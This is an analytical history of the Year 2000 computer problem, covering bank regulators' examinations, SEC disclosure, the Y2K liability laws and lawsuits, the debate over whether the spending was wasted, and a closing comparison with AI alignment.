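The regulators were also late. In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, testimony for Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), Brock (1998) told lawmakers that the regulators had completed their first assessment of institutions only in November and December 1997, months behind GAO's recommended schedule. Three of the five regulators together reported that more than 5,000 institutions, nearly all of them credit unions, were not dealing with the problem adequately. The credit unions' regulator had made formal agreements for corrective action with 4,862, roughly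 two in five of those it supervised, because they had fallen short on at least one early step.

Brock also criticised the regulators for instructions too vague to check. Banks were to be "well into" their assessments by one date and to have "largely" finished changing critical systems by another, and nobody had defined either term. He doubted that every regulator had enough technical staff to judge the repairs.

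In April 1998, the FFIEC set a more detailed timetable. Institutions needed written test plans by 30 June 1998. Those that ran their own systems had to start testing the critical ones by 1 September and substantially finish by 31 December. Those that relied on outside service providers had until 31 March 1999 to substantially complete tests with them. All critical testing was due by 30 June 1999, which left six months to fix any problems. This was a form of meta-regulation, because each institution still designed its own tests and examiners reviewed the plans.

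New guidelines that October brought the timetable much closer to a mandate. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (1999), "the 'should's' have become 'shall's'", and FFIEC had included a discussion of enforcement for the first time. Even before this, individual regulators had powers to act, from directives to a bank's board up to fines.

The best figures on enforcement come from *Testimony of John D. Hawke, Jr* (Hawke, 1999). Hawke was Comptroller of the Currency, and his office supervised about 2,600 national banks. By April 1999, the office had issued 353 supervisory directives over Y2K, taken 29 other actions such as formal agreements and consent orders, and begun the process for a stronger type of order against 53 banks. Only 18 of the directives were still outstanding. Hawke took this as a sign that enforcement worked. It does suggest that banks made the corrections examiners told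 them to make, but it can't show how many would have made them anyway as 2000 approached.

A formal order could also damage a bank's reputation, because regulators had to publish enforcement actions, whereas examination results were confidential by law. Customers of the Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation could therefore find out that the FDIC and the Federal Reserve had issued cease-and-desist orders against it for inadequate preparations.

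Some banks still missed the interim dates. About 75% of national banks had fully tested their own critical systems by the end of 1998, and 95% had three months later. Around a quarter missed the March 1999 date for tests with outside providers. Nearly 97% of all banks and thrifts were rated satisfactory at the end of that month. American Banker's *Testing Lag Causes Slight Drop In Year-2000 Readiness Grades* reported 10,042 ratings of "satisfactory", 313 of "needs improvement" and 24 of "unsatisfactory".

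At a hearing recorded in *Finalizing Bank Preparedness for the Year 2000* (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, 1999), the committee's chairman asked whether some banks were getting satisfactory ratings without meeting adequate standards. Its senior Democrat said that regulators, and even examiners within one agency, interpreted key terms differently. Hawke acknowledged that neither his office nor FFIEC had previously defined "substantially complete". His examiners now took it to mean that a bank would finish within two weeks of the June deadline. He also described checks on the ratings, including reviews by staff who had no part in the original examinations. The ratings were somewhat imprecise, but they did involve a review of each bank's work by someone outside the bank.

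### Telling investors

For companies outside banking, the main federal tool was disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about anything likely to materially affect their business. In July 1997, its chairman, Arthur Levitt, testified that the existing rules were sufficient and that no regulatory action would be as severe as the market's reaction. Senator Christopher Dodd objected that by the time the market reacted, it might be too late.

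Investors had little to react to, because by April 1998 nearly half of the 250 largest public companies had disclosed nothing about Y2K or too little to show their progress. Some had reasoned that they only needed to report the cost of the repair if it was material. After Senator Robert Bennett introduced a bill to require specific disclosures, the SEC promised guidance to correct this reading. Companies had to consider the consequences of not finishing the repair, which could be far more serious than its cost.

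More companies then mentioned the problem, but the SEC and other witnesses agreed that the quality of the disclosures had not improved. Lawyers advised companies to say as little as the law allowed, partly for fear of lawsuits. Many companies privately suggested to Senate staff that they would rather pay an SEC fine than see their share price fall. Levitt was probably right that investors could punish a company more severely than the SEC, but this gave companies that were behind on their repairs a strong reason to hide it. The SEC had no equivalent of the bank examiners who checked repairs on site.

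### The February 1999 comparison

In its February 1999 report, the Senate committee judged that insurance, investment services and banking, all heavily regulated, were furthest ahead. It credited early attention to the problem and oversight by regulators and Congress. In its summary, the committee reported that 95% of banks, thrifts and credit unions had satisfactory ratings, but that figure came from examinations of banks and thrifts, and credit unions did slightly worse. Over 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized businesses had not yet addressed the problem. Only about half of electric utilities had finished their repairs by December 1998.

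Examiners produced the bank ratings, but the figures for most other industries came from surveys in which firms described their own progress. The committee compared this to letting students grade their own tests, and some industries would not show it the results. If firms exaggerated their progress, the real gap between banks and other industries was wider than it looked. The figure for doctors, however, may overstate the problem. Elsewhere in its report, the committee cited a claim by the Gartner Group, a research firm, that 90% of doctors' offices were unaware of their exposure. A doctor who has never checked may have a serious fault or none at all.

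Even with perfect figures, the comparison would not isolate the effect of regulation. Banks and insurers constantly calculate interest, repayments and expiry dates, so they had more date-dependent systems than most firms. They also had more to lose, because customers who doubted a bank's records could withdraw their money. The largest also had the budgets for the work, as Citicorp's $600 million shows. These three differences would have put finance ahead even without a regulator. In July 1997, before the regulators had completed their first assessment, the Senate heard that large banks had started well before other industries.

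Regulation alone wasn't enough either. Electric utilities and hospitals are also publicly regulated, and both lagged. Banking differed because its regulators examined banks on site for this particular fault and checked their progress against set dates.

Small banks offer better evidence that the examinations mattered. In March 1999, 97% of national banks with less than $100 million in assets had a satisfactory rating, compared with 88% of those with more than $1 billion. Half of small and medium-sized businesses, by contrast, had not begun repairs. Size and budget can't explain that difference. But small banks depended on dates more than a typical small business did, and they often bought their computing from specialist companies, whose repairs could serve many banks at once. Regulators examined many of those companies too, so it is harder to separate the effect of supervision from the effect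 of a shared supplier.

The credit unions also improved greatly between the 4,862 agreements of early 1998 and the committee's report a year later. But the deadline was a year closer, and firms that no examiner visited were speeding up as well. Young, who worked in financial systems, recalled that federal examiners had to provide the push in "a few cases". This is consistent with supervision having helped small institutions and stragglers most, and having done less for the large banks that already had strong reasons to start.

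## The Year 2000 problem: fear of lawsuits and the law that limited them

Customers could sue even firms that no examiner visited, and by 1998 American companies were worrying about Y2K lawsuits as well as Y2K failures. The threat of lawsuits gave companies reason to repair their systems, but also to keep quiet about the defects. Congress responded with two laws, one to encourage firms to share information and another to limit the lawsuits.

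### The first suits

Produce Palace, a grocery store in Warren, Michigan, brought what became known as the first Y2K lawsuit. Its co-owner, Mark Yarsike, described the case at a hearing recorded in *Y2K in the Courts* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 1999). He had spent almost $100,000 on computerised tills, which crashed on opening day and kept crashing. It took over a year and more than 200 service calls to discover that credit cards expiring in 2000 were causing the crashes. The store claimed that the tills could stay down for up to five hours after someone tried to use such a card, according to *Distributing liability* (Mulvin, 2020), a history of the legal battles over Y2K.

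In mid-1997 the store sued the maker, TEC America, which replied that it had no contract with the store and had given it no warranty. TEC also made a claim against All American Cash Register, the vendor that had installed the tills, and countersued the store for bringing a frivolous case. A judge dismissed several of the store's claims, but the parties settled some months later for $250,000, of which TEC paid $240,000 and the vendor $10,000.

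Yarsike thought TEC had settled only because it feared facing a jury. Mulvin sees the case as a sign that the costs of Y2K errors might fall on whichever company could most easily afford to pay. The store received the money after it had lost customers and bought a second system.

Some buyers sued before anything had failed. Michael Spencer, a plaintiffs' lawyer, told the same hearing about a business owner on Long Island who had bought accounting software in 1995 for about $12,000, with a five-year warranty. In 1997 the owner learned that the software had a Y2K fault and that the repair would cost him about $2,500. The warranty gave him a claim before the fault caused any harm, and Spencer's firm filed a class action. About three days later, the maker's lawyer called to offer a free repair to customers in the same position. This is the winning lawyer's own account, but it shows how a lawsuit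 could produce a repair before the deadline.

Other warranty claims failed. SCL's *Battling over the Bug* describes a claimant who lost because her software could handle dates after 1999 in its four-digit mode, which was explained in the manual she had not read.

Plaintiffs had filed at least 16 Y2K suits by September 1998, including six against Intuit over older versions of its Quicken software. Shareholders filed some of the 16, accusing companies of exaggerating how much business the problem would bring them. By mid-1999, one settlement had a potential value of more than $50 million, according to FindLaw's *Litigation Already Underway* (1999).

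Insurers tried to avoid covering Year 2000 losses. The American Association of Insurance Services proposed an exclusion for damage caused by a computer's failure to recognise "any encoded, abbreviated, or encrypted date or time", which was broad enough to exclude date faults unrelated to 2000. A firm with such a policy would have to pay for the damage itself, so it would have more reason to repair its systems. But if the firm had few assets, the exclusion would also leave its victims with less to collect.

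### The trillion-dollar forecast

In early 1999, supporters of new legislation often cited a forecast that Y2K litigation would cost $1 trillion. Senator Orrin Hatch, chair of the Judiciary Committee, explained one way to reach that figure. The Gartner Group had estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and another research firm, Giga Information Group, expected litigation to cost two to three dollars for every dollar spent on repairs. Together, these estimates imply litigation costs of $600 billion to $1.8 trillion. Mulvin attributes a $1 trillion prediction to Gartner itself. Gartner's research director said "Nobody really knows" and had also seen estimates of $3 trillion.

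Hatch's calculation makes litigation proportional to spending on repairs, so the forecast rises as firms repair more, even though more repairs should leave fewer failures to sue over. Hatch also quoted Capers Jones, a software consultant, who expected more than ten dollars of litigation and damages for every dollar *not* spent on repairs. Under that ratio, litigation at least falls as firms repair more, but nobody knew how much necessary work firms would leave undone.

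Lawyers on both sides distrusted the figure. Spencer said that no intellectually honest observer could support it. Charles Rothfeld, who represented the semiconductor industry and the accounting profession, agreed that nobody could have great confidence in it but still expected an enormous number of suits. His better evidence was that 500 law firms had set up Y2K practice groups by August 1998, which shows that lawyers expected business but doesn't show that their clients would have losses to sue over. Senator Robert Bennett, the special committee's chairman, suspected that the figure was too high but said that Lloyd's of London was treating it as correct.

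### A reason to repair and a reason to say nothing

In Shavell's model, a firm that expects to pay for harm takes more care. The model doesn't include what the firm tells other people, which mattered a great deal for Y2K. A supplier could be sued for wrongly telling customers its product was ready, and customers could use any fault it admitted against it in court. This is partly why lawyers advised companies to say so little, even to investors.

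This silence made other firms' repairs harder, because a hospital that couldn't find out whether a device contained a faulty chip had to test the device or replace it. The Senate committee reported that sharing data could have saved companies time, and that the reasons they most often gave for disclosing so little were fear of litigation and loss of competitive advantage. Those were the companies' own explanations, and a company that was behind on its repairs would have found it less embarrassing to cite the risk of lawsuits than to admit the delay.

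Congress stated in the findings of its 1999 law that fear of liability was also leading people with technical expertise to avoid Y2K repair projects altogether. The law gives no figures, so it is hard to know how common this was.

### The 1998 disclosure law

In July 1998 the White House proposed a bill to remedy the silence (Burton, *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*), and President Clinton signed it that October. Under the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), anyone suing over a false or misleading Y2K statement had to prove that it was material and that its maker knew it was false, meant to deceive, or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. The evidence had to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than usual in civil cases, so anyone who made an honest mistake was fairly safe from liability.

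A firm could also label a written statement as a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". With some exceptions, an opponent in a private lawsuit then could not use the document to prove that its contents were true, so a supplier could admit a fault without the admission becoming evidence against it. The law also let competitors work together on repairs without breaching antitrust rules, as long as they did not fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts.

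These protections covered a firm's statements but left it liable for the faults, so in principle the law removed a reason to stay silent and firms still had as much reason to make repairs. Regulators could still demand information, and sellers' advertisements to consumers were not protected.

It is less clear how much firms disclosed as a result. Five months later, Senator Jon Kyl, who had helped draft the law, called it a good first step but "obviously inadequate", because fear of liability was still holding companies back. Senator Christopher Dodd thought it had made a significant contribution. But administrators at a Connecticut hospital had just told him they were struggling to get assurances from makers of medical devices, and that some equipment they had recently bought was faulty.

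### The Y2K Act

Business groups also wanted protection from lawsuits over the faults. In early 1999, a coalition of about 90 industry representatives, led by the US Chamber of Commerce, drafted a proposal. Trial lawyers, consumer groups and the White House opposed it. According to Mulvin, both parties were courting the technology industry, and Republicans hoped to force Vice President Al Gore to choose between it and the trial lawyers, traditional Democratic allies. Clinton had threatened a veto but signed the bill on 20 July 1999 after winning minor changes.

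Under the *Y2K Act* (1999), a customer who wanted damages first had to send a written notice, and the firm had 30 days to reply. If the firm proposed a repair or offered mediation, the customer had to wait another 60 days before suing. If it ignored the notice, the customer could sue as soon as the 30 days were over. Mulvin writes that the law gave all companies 90 days to fix a fault, but only firms that proposed a repair or offered mediation got the additional 60 days.

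The Act also changed who paid when several firms had contributed to a loss. Suppose a court awards a customer $1 million for a failure that was 20% the fault of a software maker and 80% the fault of an installer that has since gone bankrupt. Under joint liability, the customer could collect the full $1 million from the software maker. Under the Act, the maker would owe its own $200,000 and, for most plaintiffs, 20% of the $800,000 that nobody could collect from the installer. It would pay $360,000, and the customer would bear the other $640,000. Joint liability had partly addressed the problem of judgment-proof firms by making richer defendants cover what those firms couldn't pay, and the Act moved much of that loss to the victim.

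The rule had exceptions. A firm remained jointly liable if it had knowingly committed fraud or intended the injury. A firm sued by an individual consumer over a household product also had to cover any shares that the consumer couldn't collect from the other defendants. The rule didn't apply to contract claims.

Despite the lobbying by large companies, the Act capped punitive damages only for businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees and for individuals worth no more than $500,000. They could owe at most three times the compensatory damages or $250,000, whichever was less, unless they had specifically intended the injury. Plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence to win punitive damages from a firm of any size.

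A less prominent section of the Act may have mattered more to businesses like Produce Palace. Plaintiffs making tort claims, such as negligence, generally couldn't recover lost sales or the cost of an interruption to business unless a contract provided for it or the losses followed from damage to other physical property. Courts already limited many negligence claims in a similar way, but a store whose tills had crashed, and whose supplier denied having any contract with it, would have had a harder case under the Act. Rothfeld had assured Yarsike in March that none of the bills then before Congress would have affected his suit.

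Under another section of the law, plaintiffs couldn't recover losses they could reasonably have avoided by using available information, including anything the defendant had published about how to fix the fault. A firm could therefore reduce what it might owe its customers by warning them and explaining the repair.

The Act didn't apply to personal injury claims, and hardly applied to securities claims. It excused some breaches of federal reporting rules if a Y2K failure had caused them, but not breaches of rules protecting the safety of the banking system.

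### Would the limits slow down repairs?

The president of the Association of Trial Lawyers of America argued that limits on lawsuits would discourage repairs. Senator John Edwards, a former trial lawyer, said a firm might wait to see what broke and who complained, then use the 90 days to copy a solution someone else had developed. Rothfeld replied that the delay did not take away any of the customer's rights, so a firm that waited until it had caused harm would still have to pay for that harm.

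Rothfeld's reply is sound for the waiting period by itself but weaker for the Act as a whole, because a customer who could sue after 90 days might still be unable to recover its lost sales. In the economic models, this limit on recovery lowers the share of the harm the firm expects to bear.

Industry argued that lawsuits used up money and attention that firms needed for repairs. Hatch said that every dollar spent on defending a suit was a dollar not spent on fixing the problem. That is true only if a firm's budget is fixed, and a company facing a large legal bill could presumably still pay its programmers. His argument is more convincing for small software makers, or for engineers who would have to leave their repairs to help prepare a defence. Both sides had a financial interest in the outcome, since trial lawyers earned their living from suits and the companies wanted to avoid paying for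 them.

The timing makes both predictions hard to test. Clinton signed the Act less than six months before the deadline, and three weeks after banks were supposed to have finished testing their critical systems. Large companies had planned or completed most of their work by then, so the Act came too late to discourage repairs they had already made or to free much money for them.

Firms might have reacted to the bill earlier, while Congress was still debating it. Dodd said in March 1999 that he and Bennett worried that even discussing limits on liability would encourage some businesses to do less. The many small businesses that had not started repairs in early 1999 could most easily have changed their plans, but a good number of them already planned to do nothing. Nobody seems to have measured whether the bill led them to do more or less work. The disclosure law had a better chance of affecting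 repairs because it came more than 14 months before the deadline.

### The suits that followed

Hatch had warned that an avalanche of suits would arrive on or about 3 January 2000. GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (September 2000) identified 95 cases. Plaintiffs had filed two in 1997, 51 in 1998, 41 in 1999 and only one in 2000.

The true number was probably higher. Most state courts and the federal courts didn't record whether a case involved Y2K, and only Hawaii and New Jersey could search their records for such cases. GAO had to rely on legal databases and lists that law firms and insurers' lawyers had compiled, and it finished its work in August 2000. It also couldn't count disputes that firms had settled after receiving a notice. Still, these gaps can't plausibly account for a trillion dollars' worth of lawsuits.

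The low number of cases doesn't show that the Act prevented the many lawsuits that were feared. More than half of the cases came before the period the Act covered, and customers whose computers kept working in January 2000 had little reason to sue. Only 18 of the 42 later cases invoked the Act. In 15 of those 18, the defendant invoked it first, often to move the case from state to federal court or to challenge a class action.

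Senator Patrick Leahy, who had asked for the study, said it confirmed that big companies had mostly used the law to delay or sidetrack relief for consumers (Nextgov, *GAO finds few Y2K-related lawsuits*, 2000). Harris Miller, president of a technology trade association, answered that Congress had meant to prevent groundless suits and had not stopped anyone from going to court. The 15 cases only weakly support Leahy's claim, since one would expect defendants to invoke a law that protects them.

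In most of the 18 cases, the plaintiff wanted a manufacturer to pay for replacing or upgrading a system so that it could handle the year 2000. The parties argued mainly over who should pay for repairs, and much less over harm from failures.

Large companies had the same argument with their insurers. FindLaw's *Recent Developments* (1999) describes "sue and labor" suits, named after an insurance clause that covers a policyholder's costs of preventing an insured loss. The companies argued that insurers should reimburse their Y2K repairs because the repairs had prevented such losses. If these suits had generally succeeded, insurers would have paid for repairs that firms had made largely to protect themselves.

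GAO found 11 cases about insurance coverage, including suits by Xerox, GTE and Kmart. In one of the two Xerox cases, the court ruled that the Y2K Act didn't apply to insurance disputes. Kmart's insurers argued that they owed nothing because Kmart had upgraded its systems to comply with the 1998 disclosure act, but that act didn't require upgrades.

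## The Year 2000 problem: what the quiet outcome can and cannot show

Most computers kept working in 2000, so few customers sued, but people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason. The examiners, auditors and lawyers who pressed firms to make repairs did a useful job if the repairs prevented widespread failures, but they made firms waste a great deal of money if most systems would have kept working anyway.

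### The bill and the damage

The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 problem. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem put the federal government's part at $8.5 billion. These figures are rough. The Gartner Group's estimate for the United States was $150 billion to $225 billion, and many organisations based their estimates on a count of their lines of code, often at a dollar a line. Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence is poor. The totals probably include some new equipment that firms would have bought a few years later anyway.

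In the two months after the date change, the committee gathered reports of hundreds of faults. Organisations had corrected most of them quickly, and none had caused serious disruption. Some Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Thomas lists reports of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, and of wind-shear alarms that failed at six American airports until technicians restarted them. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for supposedly keeping a film for 100 years. In one of the more worrying failures, a mistake in the Pentagon's own fix stopped it from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and it received very little data from five satellites for several days.

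At least one fault did serious harm to patients. The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used a program to estimate the risk that a pregnant woman's baby would have Down's syndrome, based partly on her age. From 4 January 2000, the program miscalculated ages, so 150 women, most of them over 35, were told that their risk was low when it was high, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions.

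Staff had noticed that the results looked odd, but assumed that a different mix of women was coming for tests. The official report blamed overconfidence after the service's earlier success. A routine audit found the error on 24 May, although Thomas credits the discovery to a health visitor who noticed an unusual number of births. Fix on failure requires someone to notice the failure, which is hard when a program keeps running and gives plausible answers.

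### Quiggin's case that firms wasted the money

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in the press before 2000 that people were exaggerating the danger. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepted that the repairs had prevented some relatively minor problems, but concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. He thought organisations should have repaired the few critical systems that had to run continuously beforehand, and fixed most others when they failed.

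His main evidence is that countries and organisations that did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems. The British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but Italy had no serious trouble. Schools and small businesses that had made no repairs also reopened in January with few or no problems.

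The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, replied that small firms might have had faults and fixed them without telling anyone. In earlier surveys, over 70% of companies had reported Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them. Quiggin drew the obvious conclusion that fix on failure had worked for most small businesses.

He also thought organisations could have known this by mid-1999. Many had accounting years that began during 1999, so their software was already working with the year 2000, and nobody reported a critical failure. The working-paper version of Quiggin (2004) gives Gartner's forecast of when failures would happen: 35% during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of 2000. The forecast implied about twice as many failures after 1999 as during it, so since there had been no critical failures in 1999,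 Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

This is a good argument against the forecasts of collapse, but it doesn't rule out a few critical failures. If critical failures happen independently, seeing none in a year is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number of up to three. Using Gartner's split, that means up to five or six in 2000. The failures people feared most were also not independent, because they would have happened when many clocks changed at once. The Swedish reactor shut down in a test when its operators moved the clock forward, and a new accounting year would not have revealed that fault. Organisations had also made many repairs by mid-1999. Quiggin notes that some of those starting their new accounting year were poorly prepared, but without knowing how many, it is difficult to say what unrepaired systems would have done.

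### Blame for doing too little

Fix on failure may have been enough, yet many large organisations rejected it. Quiggin argues that they did so because managers expected blame for doing too little and almost none for doing too much. Suppose checking a system costs $100,000, and an unchecked system has a 1% chance of failing and costing the firm $1 million. The expected loss is only $10,000, so the firm should leave the system alone. But a manager who could lose their job over a failure, and would face no criticism for spending the $100,000, will have the system checked. If nothing then goes wrong, the manager can say that the check worked.

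Lawsuits increased this imbalance. Quiggin thought that juries had little sympathy for firms that ignored a known risk, even an unlikely one. Jurors could understand the date fault, and firms could repair their software completely, though this was expensive. This resembles the case in Kolstad and colleagues' model where firms are fairly sure what a court will demand and therefore take too much care.

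Some managers reportedly kept their doubts quiet. One anonymous IT manager told Computerworld about voicing an opinion, being "promptly called on the carpet" and going back to writing contingency plans. The manager of a large British project told Stuart Umpleby, a researcher at George Washington University, that he expected the effects to be small but didn't tell his superiors because he needed their support to get changes made.

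Earlier, however, managers had faced the opposite pressure. In 1986, the computer security manager at a British bank warned that its new accounting software would start to fail in 1999. The board had already approved the software, and his superiors were furious. He resigned the next year. The bank eventually spent a large sum fixing the fault. It seems that managers got into trouble for disagreeing with the prevailing view in their organisation, and that by 1998 large organisations thought repairs were necessary.

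Quiggin also claimed that only English-speaking countries mounted a large official response, and he attributed this to lawsuits. But the Senate committee's final report notes that some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States, and neither country has the common-law tradition of litigation that Quiggin describes. Fear of blame may still have caused overspending there, but not necessarily fear of lawsuits.

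### Ross Anderson's survey of Cambridge

The story of the bank comes from Ross Anderson, who worked there before becoming a computer security researcher at Cambridge University. About three weeks before the deadline, and so without the benefit of hindsight, Anderson (1999) judged in *The Millennium Bug* that the average small business owner who had done nothing was probably acting rationally. He had changed his mind since July 1998, when he told colleagues that there was a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser but significant disruption, a 60% chance of harm through business failures abroad, and a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy.

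He changed his view after Cambridge University surveyed its own systems. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, whose work included treating patients, running particle accelerators and housing students. Each department listed its systems, identified the critical ones, and tested them or asked the supplier about them. Most systems were fine. Most of the faulty ones, mainly personal computers, only needed someone to reset the date in January. Others, such as a heart recorder whose tapes doctors read immediately, would show a wrong date that didn't matter to their users.

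The university had to replace a few devices, including radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three intruder alarms. None would have caused a catastrophe by failing. If an electronic lock failed, for instance, someone could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and that most of the effort had been wasted.

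But a Cambridge laboratory could safely wait only because manufacturers supplied software patches in time for all the major capital equipment that would have failed. Anderson thought the manufacturers would otherwise have been sued. His optimism did not extend to large central systems, and he still thought that a big company, perhaps a bank, might collapse. His judgement about small firms applies best to those that could return to paper records and whose mistakes would be easy to spot, a description that does not fit the Sheffield hospital's screening program.

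### Help for the late starters

Thomas and the Senate committee say that countries and firms that started late benefited from the work of those that started early. Automated tools had cut the price of repairing a line of code to pennies, although analysts had expected it to pass $4 by 1998. An accounting program of 300,000 lines would have cost $300,000 to $600,000 to repair in 1996, but only $9,000 at three cents a line. Late starters could also use software and equipment that suppliers had already corrected for earlier customers.

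The committee thought it had underestimated how much work other countries did in the last two months of 1999. It cited John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen thought probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. By the second meeting, in June 1999, nearly all of the more than 170 countries involved had begun a serious national effort. Koskinen led the American programme, so he had some stake in this conclusion.

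Italy may also have done more than Quiggin suggests. Thomas quotes estimates from the research company International Data Corporation that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999 and the United States $34 billion. Per telephone line, a crude measure of how much technology a country had, Italy spent $97, about half the American figure of $195. But 1999 was late in the American effort. The company estimated total American spending at $134 billion, so the difference over the whole period was probably much larger.

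Some late starters avoided repairs by turning their computers' clocks back, which postponed the fault but left the machines with the wrong date. Others switched off equipment that was vulnerable only at midnight, or used manual controls and kept extra staff on standby. These measures help explain the quiet outcome, but they also support Quiggin's argument, because they were often much cheaper than a full repair.

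The committee's other explanation, that firms and countries didn't report their faults, has the same difficulty. Some faults certainly went unreported, but if firms could fix them without anyone outside noticing, most were probably not very harmful.

### What Quiggin says in reply

Quiggin makes two objections to the idea that other countries' work rescued the late starters. First, advocates of a large effort had said that organisations must check vast numbers of individual devices, which another country could not do for them. Second, if countries could rely on the Americans, Australia could have done the same as Italy.

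The first objection is convincing for embedded chips but much weaker for software. Someone still has to check each factory controller, whereas one corrected version of a program can serve thousands of customers.

The second question is a good one for a country the size of Australia, which officially estimated its spending at A$12 billion. It is less useful for the United States, which had about a quarter of the world's computers. If American firms had also waited, there might have been few tools and corrected products for anyone to borrow. Waiting also looked riskier in 1996, when forecasters expected repairs to become more expensive. Quiggin's objection therefore shows that some late starters chose well, but not that waiting would have worked for everyone.

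The disagreement has since narrowed. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, a blog post from 25 years after the event, Quiggin described fix on failure as the best response except for mission-critical systems that needed exact timing. A software engineer replied that his team had found faults that would have affected a company handling pathology tests for millions of patients. Blood samples spoil, so a laboratory that stops work can't catch up later. Quiggin answered that this confirmed his point, because repairs had been worthwhile for large organisations with critical systems. He had been on the board of a government body that mostly wrote reports, where the official advice included checking the microwave ovens.

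They still disagree about ordinary errors. Another commenter mentioned the cost of correcting miscalculated capital gains taxes, and Quiggin replied that such calculations go wrong all the time and people fix them afterwards. That works well when only a few mistakes happen at a time. If every financial institution makes the same mistake in the same month, there may not be enough programmers to correct them quickly, and nobody knows how close Y2K would have come to that.

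### The chips that rarely failed

The clearest mistake in the forecasts concerned embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted that 2% to 3% of them would fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last three months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. Thomas cites a British government estimate of about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996. If these rates applied to all of them, the early forecast would mean 140 million to 210 million failures, and the later rate would mean 70,000. Rates varied between types of equipment, however, and at Kraft three of 832 controllers were faulty, or about 0.4%.

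The committee still considered the spending justified because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 suggested a serious danger. This is a reasonable defence of a manager who had to decide in 1998, but a less convincing defence of the whole effort, since organisations could have found out about the chips sooner. In a random sample of 1,000 chips, a failure rate of 2% would produce about 20 failures, while a rate of 0.001% would most likely produce none. A pooled test like this could have shown early that the average chip was safe. It could have missed a rare fault in a reactor or a hospital, so those places would still have needed their own checks.

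But Anderson complained that many organisations had spent a fortune and refused to share what they found. Britain's Medical Devices Agency declined to set up a clearing house for information about medical equipment because it couldn't verify suppliers' claims. Hundreds of hospitals and research institutes then wrote to the same manufacturers and received the same evasive letters. Some of the waste may therefore have come from organisations checking the same things separately, which could have happened even if the danger was real.

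### No comparison group

The quiet outcome does little to settle whether the danger was always small or was large but fixed by the repairs, because a quiet January was likely either way. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely might have expected a quiet January with 90% probability if the danger was small and 70% if it was large but the repairs would deal with it. Seeing one should raise their confidence that the danger was small from 50% to only about 56%. The outcome is strong evidence against a third view, held by many people in 1999, that the danger was large and the repairs were inadequate.

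A better test would compare similar organisations that spent very different amounts, counting their faults in the same way. Anderson noticed some possible pairs. His local water company was spending about £30 million, while a similar one in the north of England was spending around 1% of that. BT and Unilever were each spending over £100 million, while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. No systematic study seems to have followed them up. Australia's official account of its A$12 billion programme was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis. Umpleby warned in early 2000 that interest in Y2K had collapsed and that academics might never study it properly, and Quiggin's later post suggests he was largely right.

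In *The new productivity paradox*, Mark Anderson, Banker and Ravindran compared Y2K spending at Fortune 1000 firms with the firms' market value. On 31 March 1999, each dollar of spending was associated with about $60 of market value. If correcting dates explained this, a firm that spent $50 million would have gained $3 billion from the corrections, which is hard to believe. Many firms had used the occasion to replace clusters of old systems, and investors may have valued the new systems or the kind of company that could afford them. Market value was also measured nine months before the deadline, so the result can't show how many faults the spending prevented.

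*Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology* suggests that the upgrades may have prepared companies for online business. That would make some of the spending worthwhile even if the bug was harmless. But firms could have bought better systems without a deadline, and might have chosen them more carefully. This evidence supports modernising old computers more than it supports the checks and paperwork that Quiggin criticised.

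### Y2K as a precedent for AI

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents Y2K as an encouraging precedent for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The writer, who works on programming tools and software maintenance, thought the world had failed to coordinate against COVID-19 in March 2020 and might fail again in a race to build artificial general intelligence. Thomas's lecture seemed to the writer to offer a better example, in which people foresaw a technical catastrophe and prevented it by working together across borders.

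The argument relies on Thomas's account of Y2K. Someone who prefers Quiggin's account could use the same events to argue that experts exaggerate technical dangers, a conclusion Thomas explicitly rejects. Since the evidence doesn't show which account is right, Y2K is a weak precedent for either lesson. It does show that firms and governments can commit a great deal of money and labour to a technical risk once they believe it is real.

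One suggested reason Y2K went better than COVID is that software specialists did most of the Y2K work, while COVID required everyone to change their behaviour. In this respect AI looks more like Y2K, because much of the technical safety work falls to specialists at a few developers.

The other differences are less encouraging. The Year 2000 work had a definite end, since a bank that had repaired its systems didn't face a new variant of the date fault the following month. Firms had about three years to fit the work into their budgets. They could also set a clock forward to see what would happen if they did nothing, which one commenter thought must have been the decisive factor. AI developers can test a model before release, but they have no comparable way to see how a much more capable successor will behave.

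Another commenter compared Y2K to acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, which companies could address with a single investment at some point over several years. Alignment would be similar if a method that works for one AI system keeps working for later ones. If each more capable system needs new safety work, developers will have to keep paying for it.

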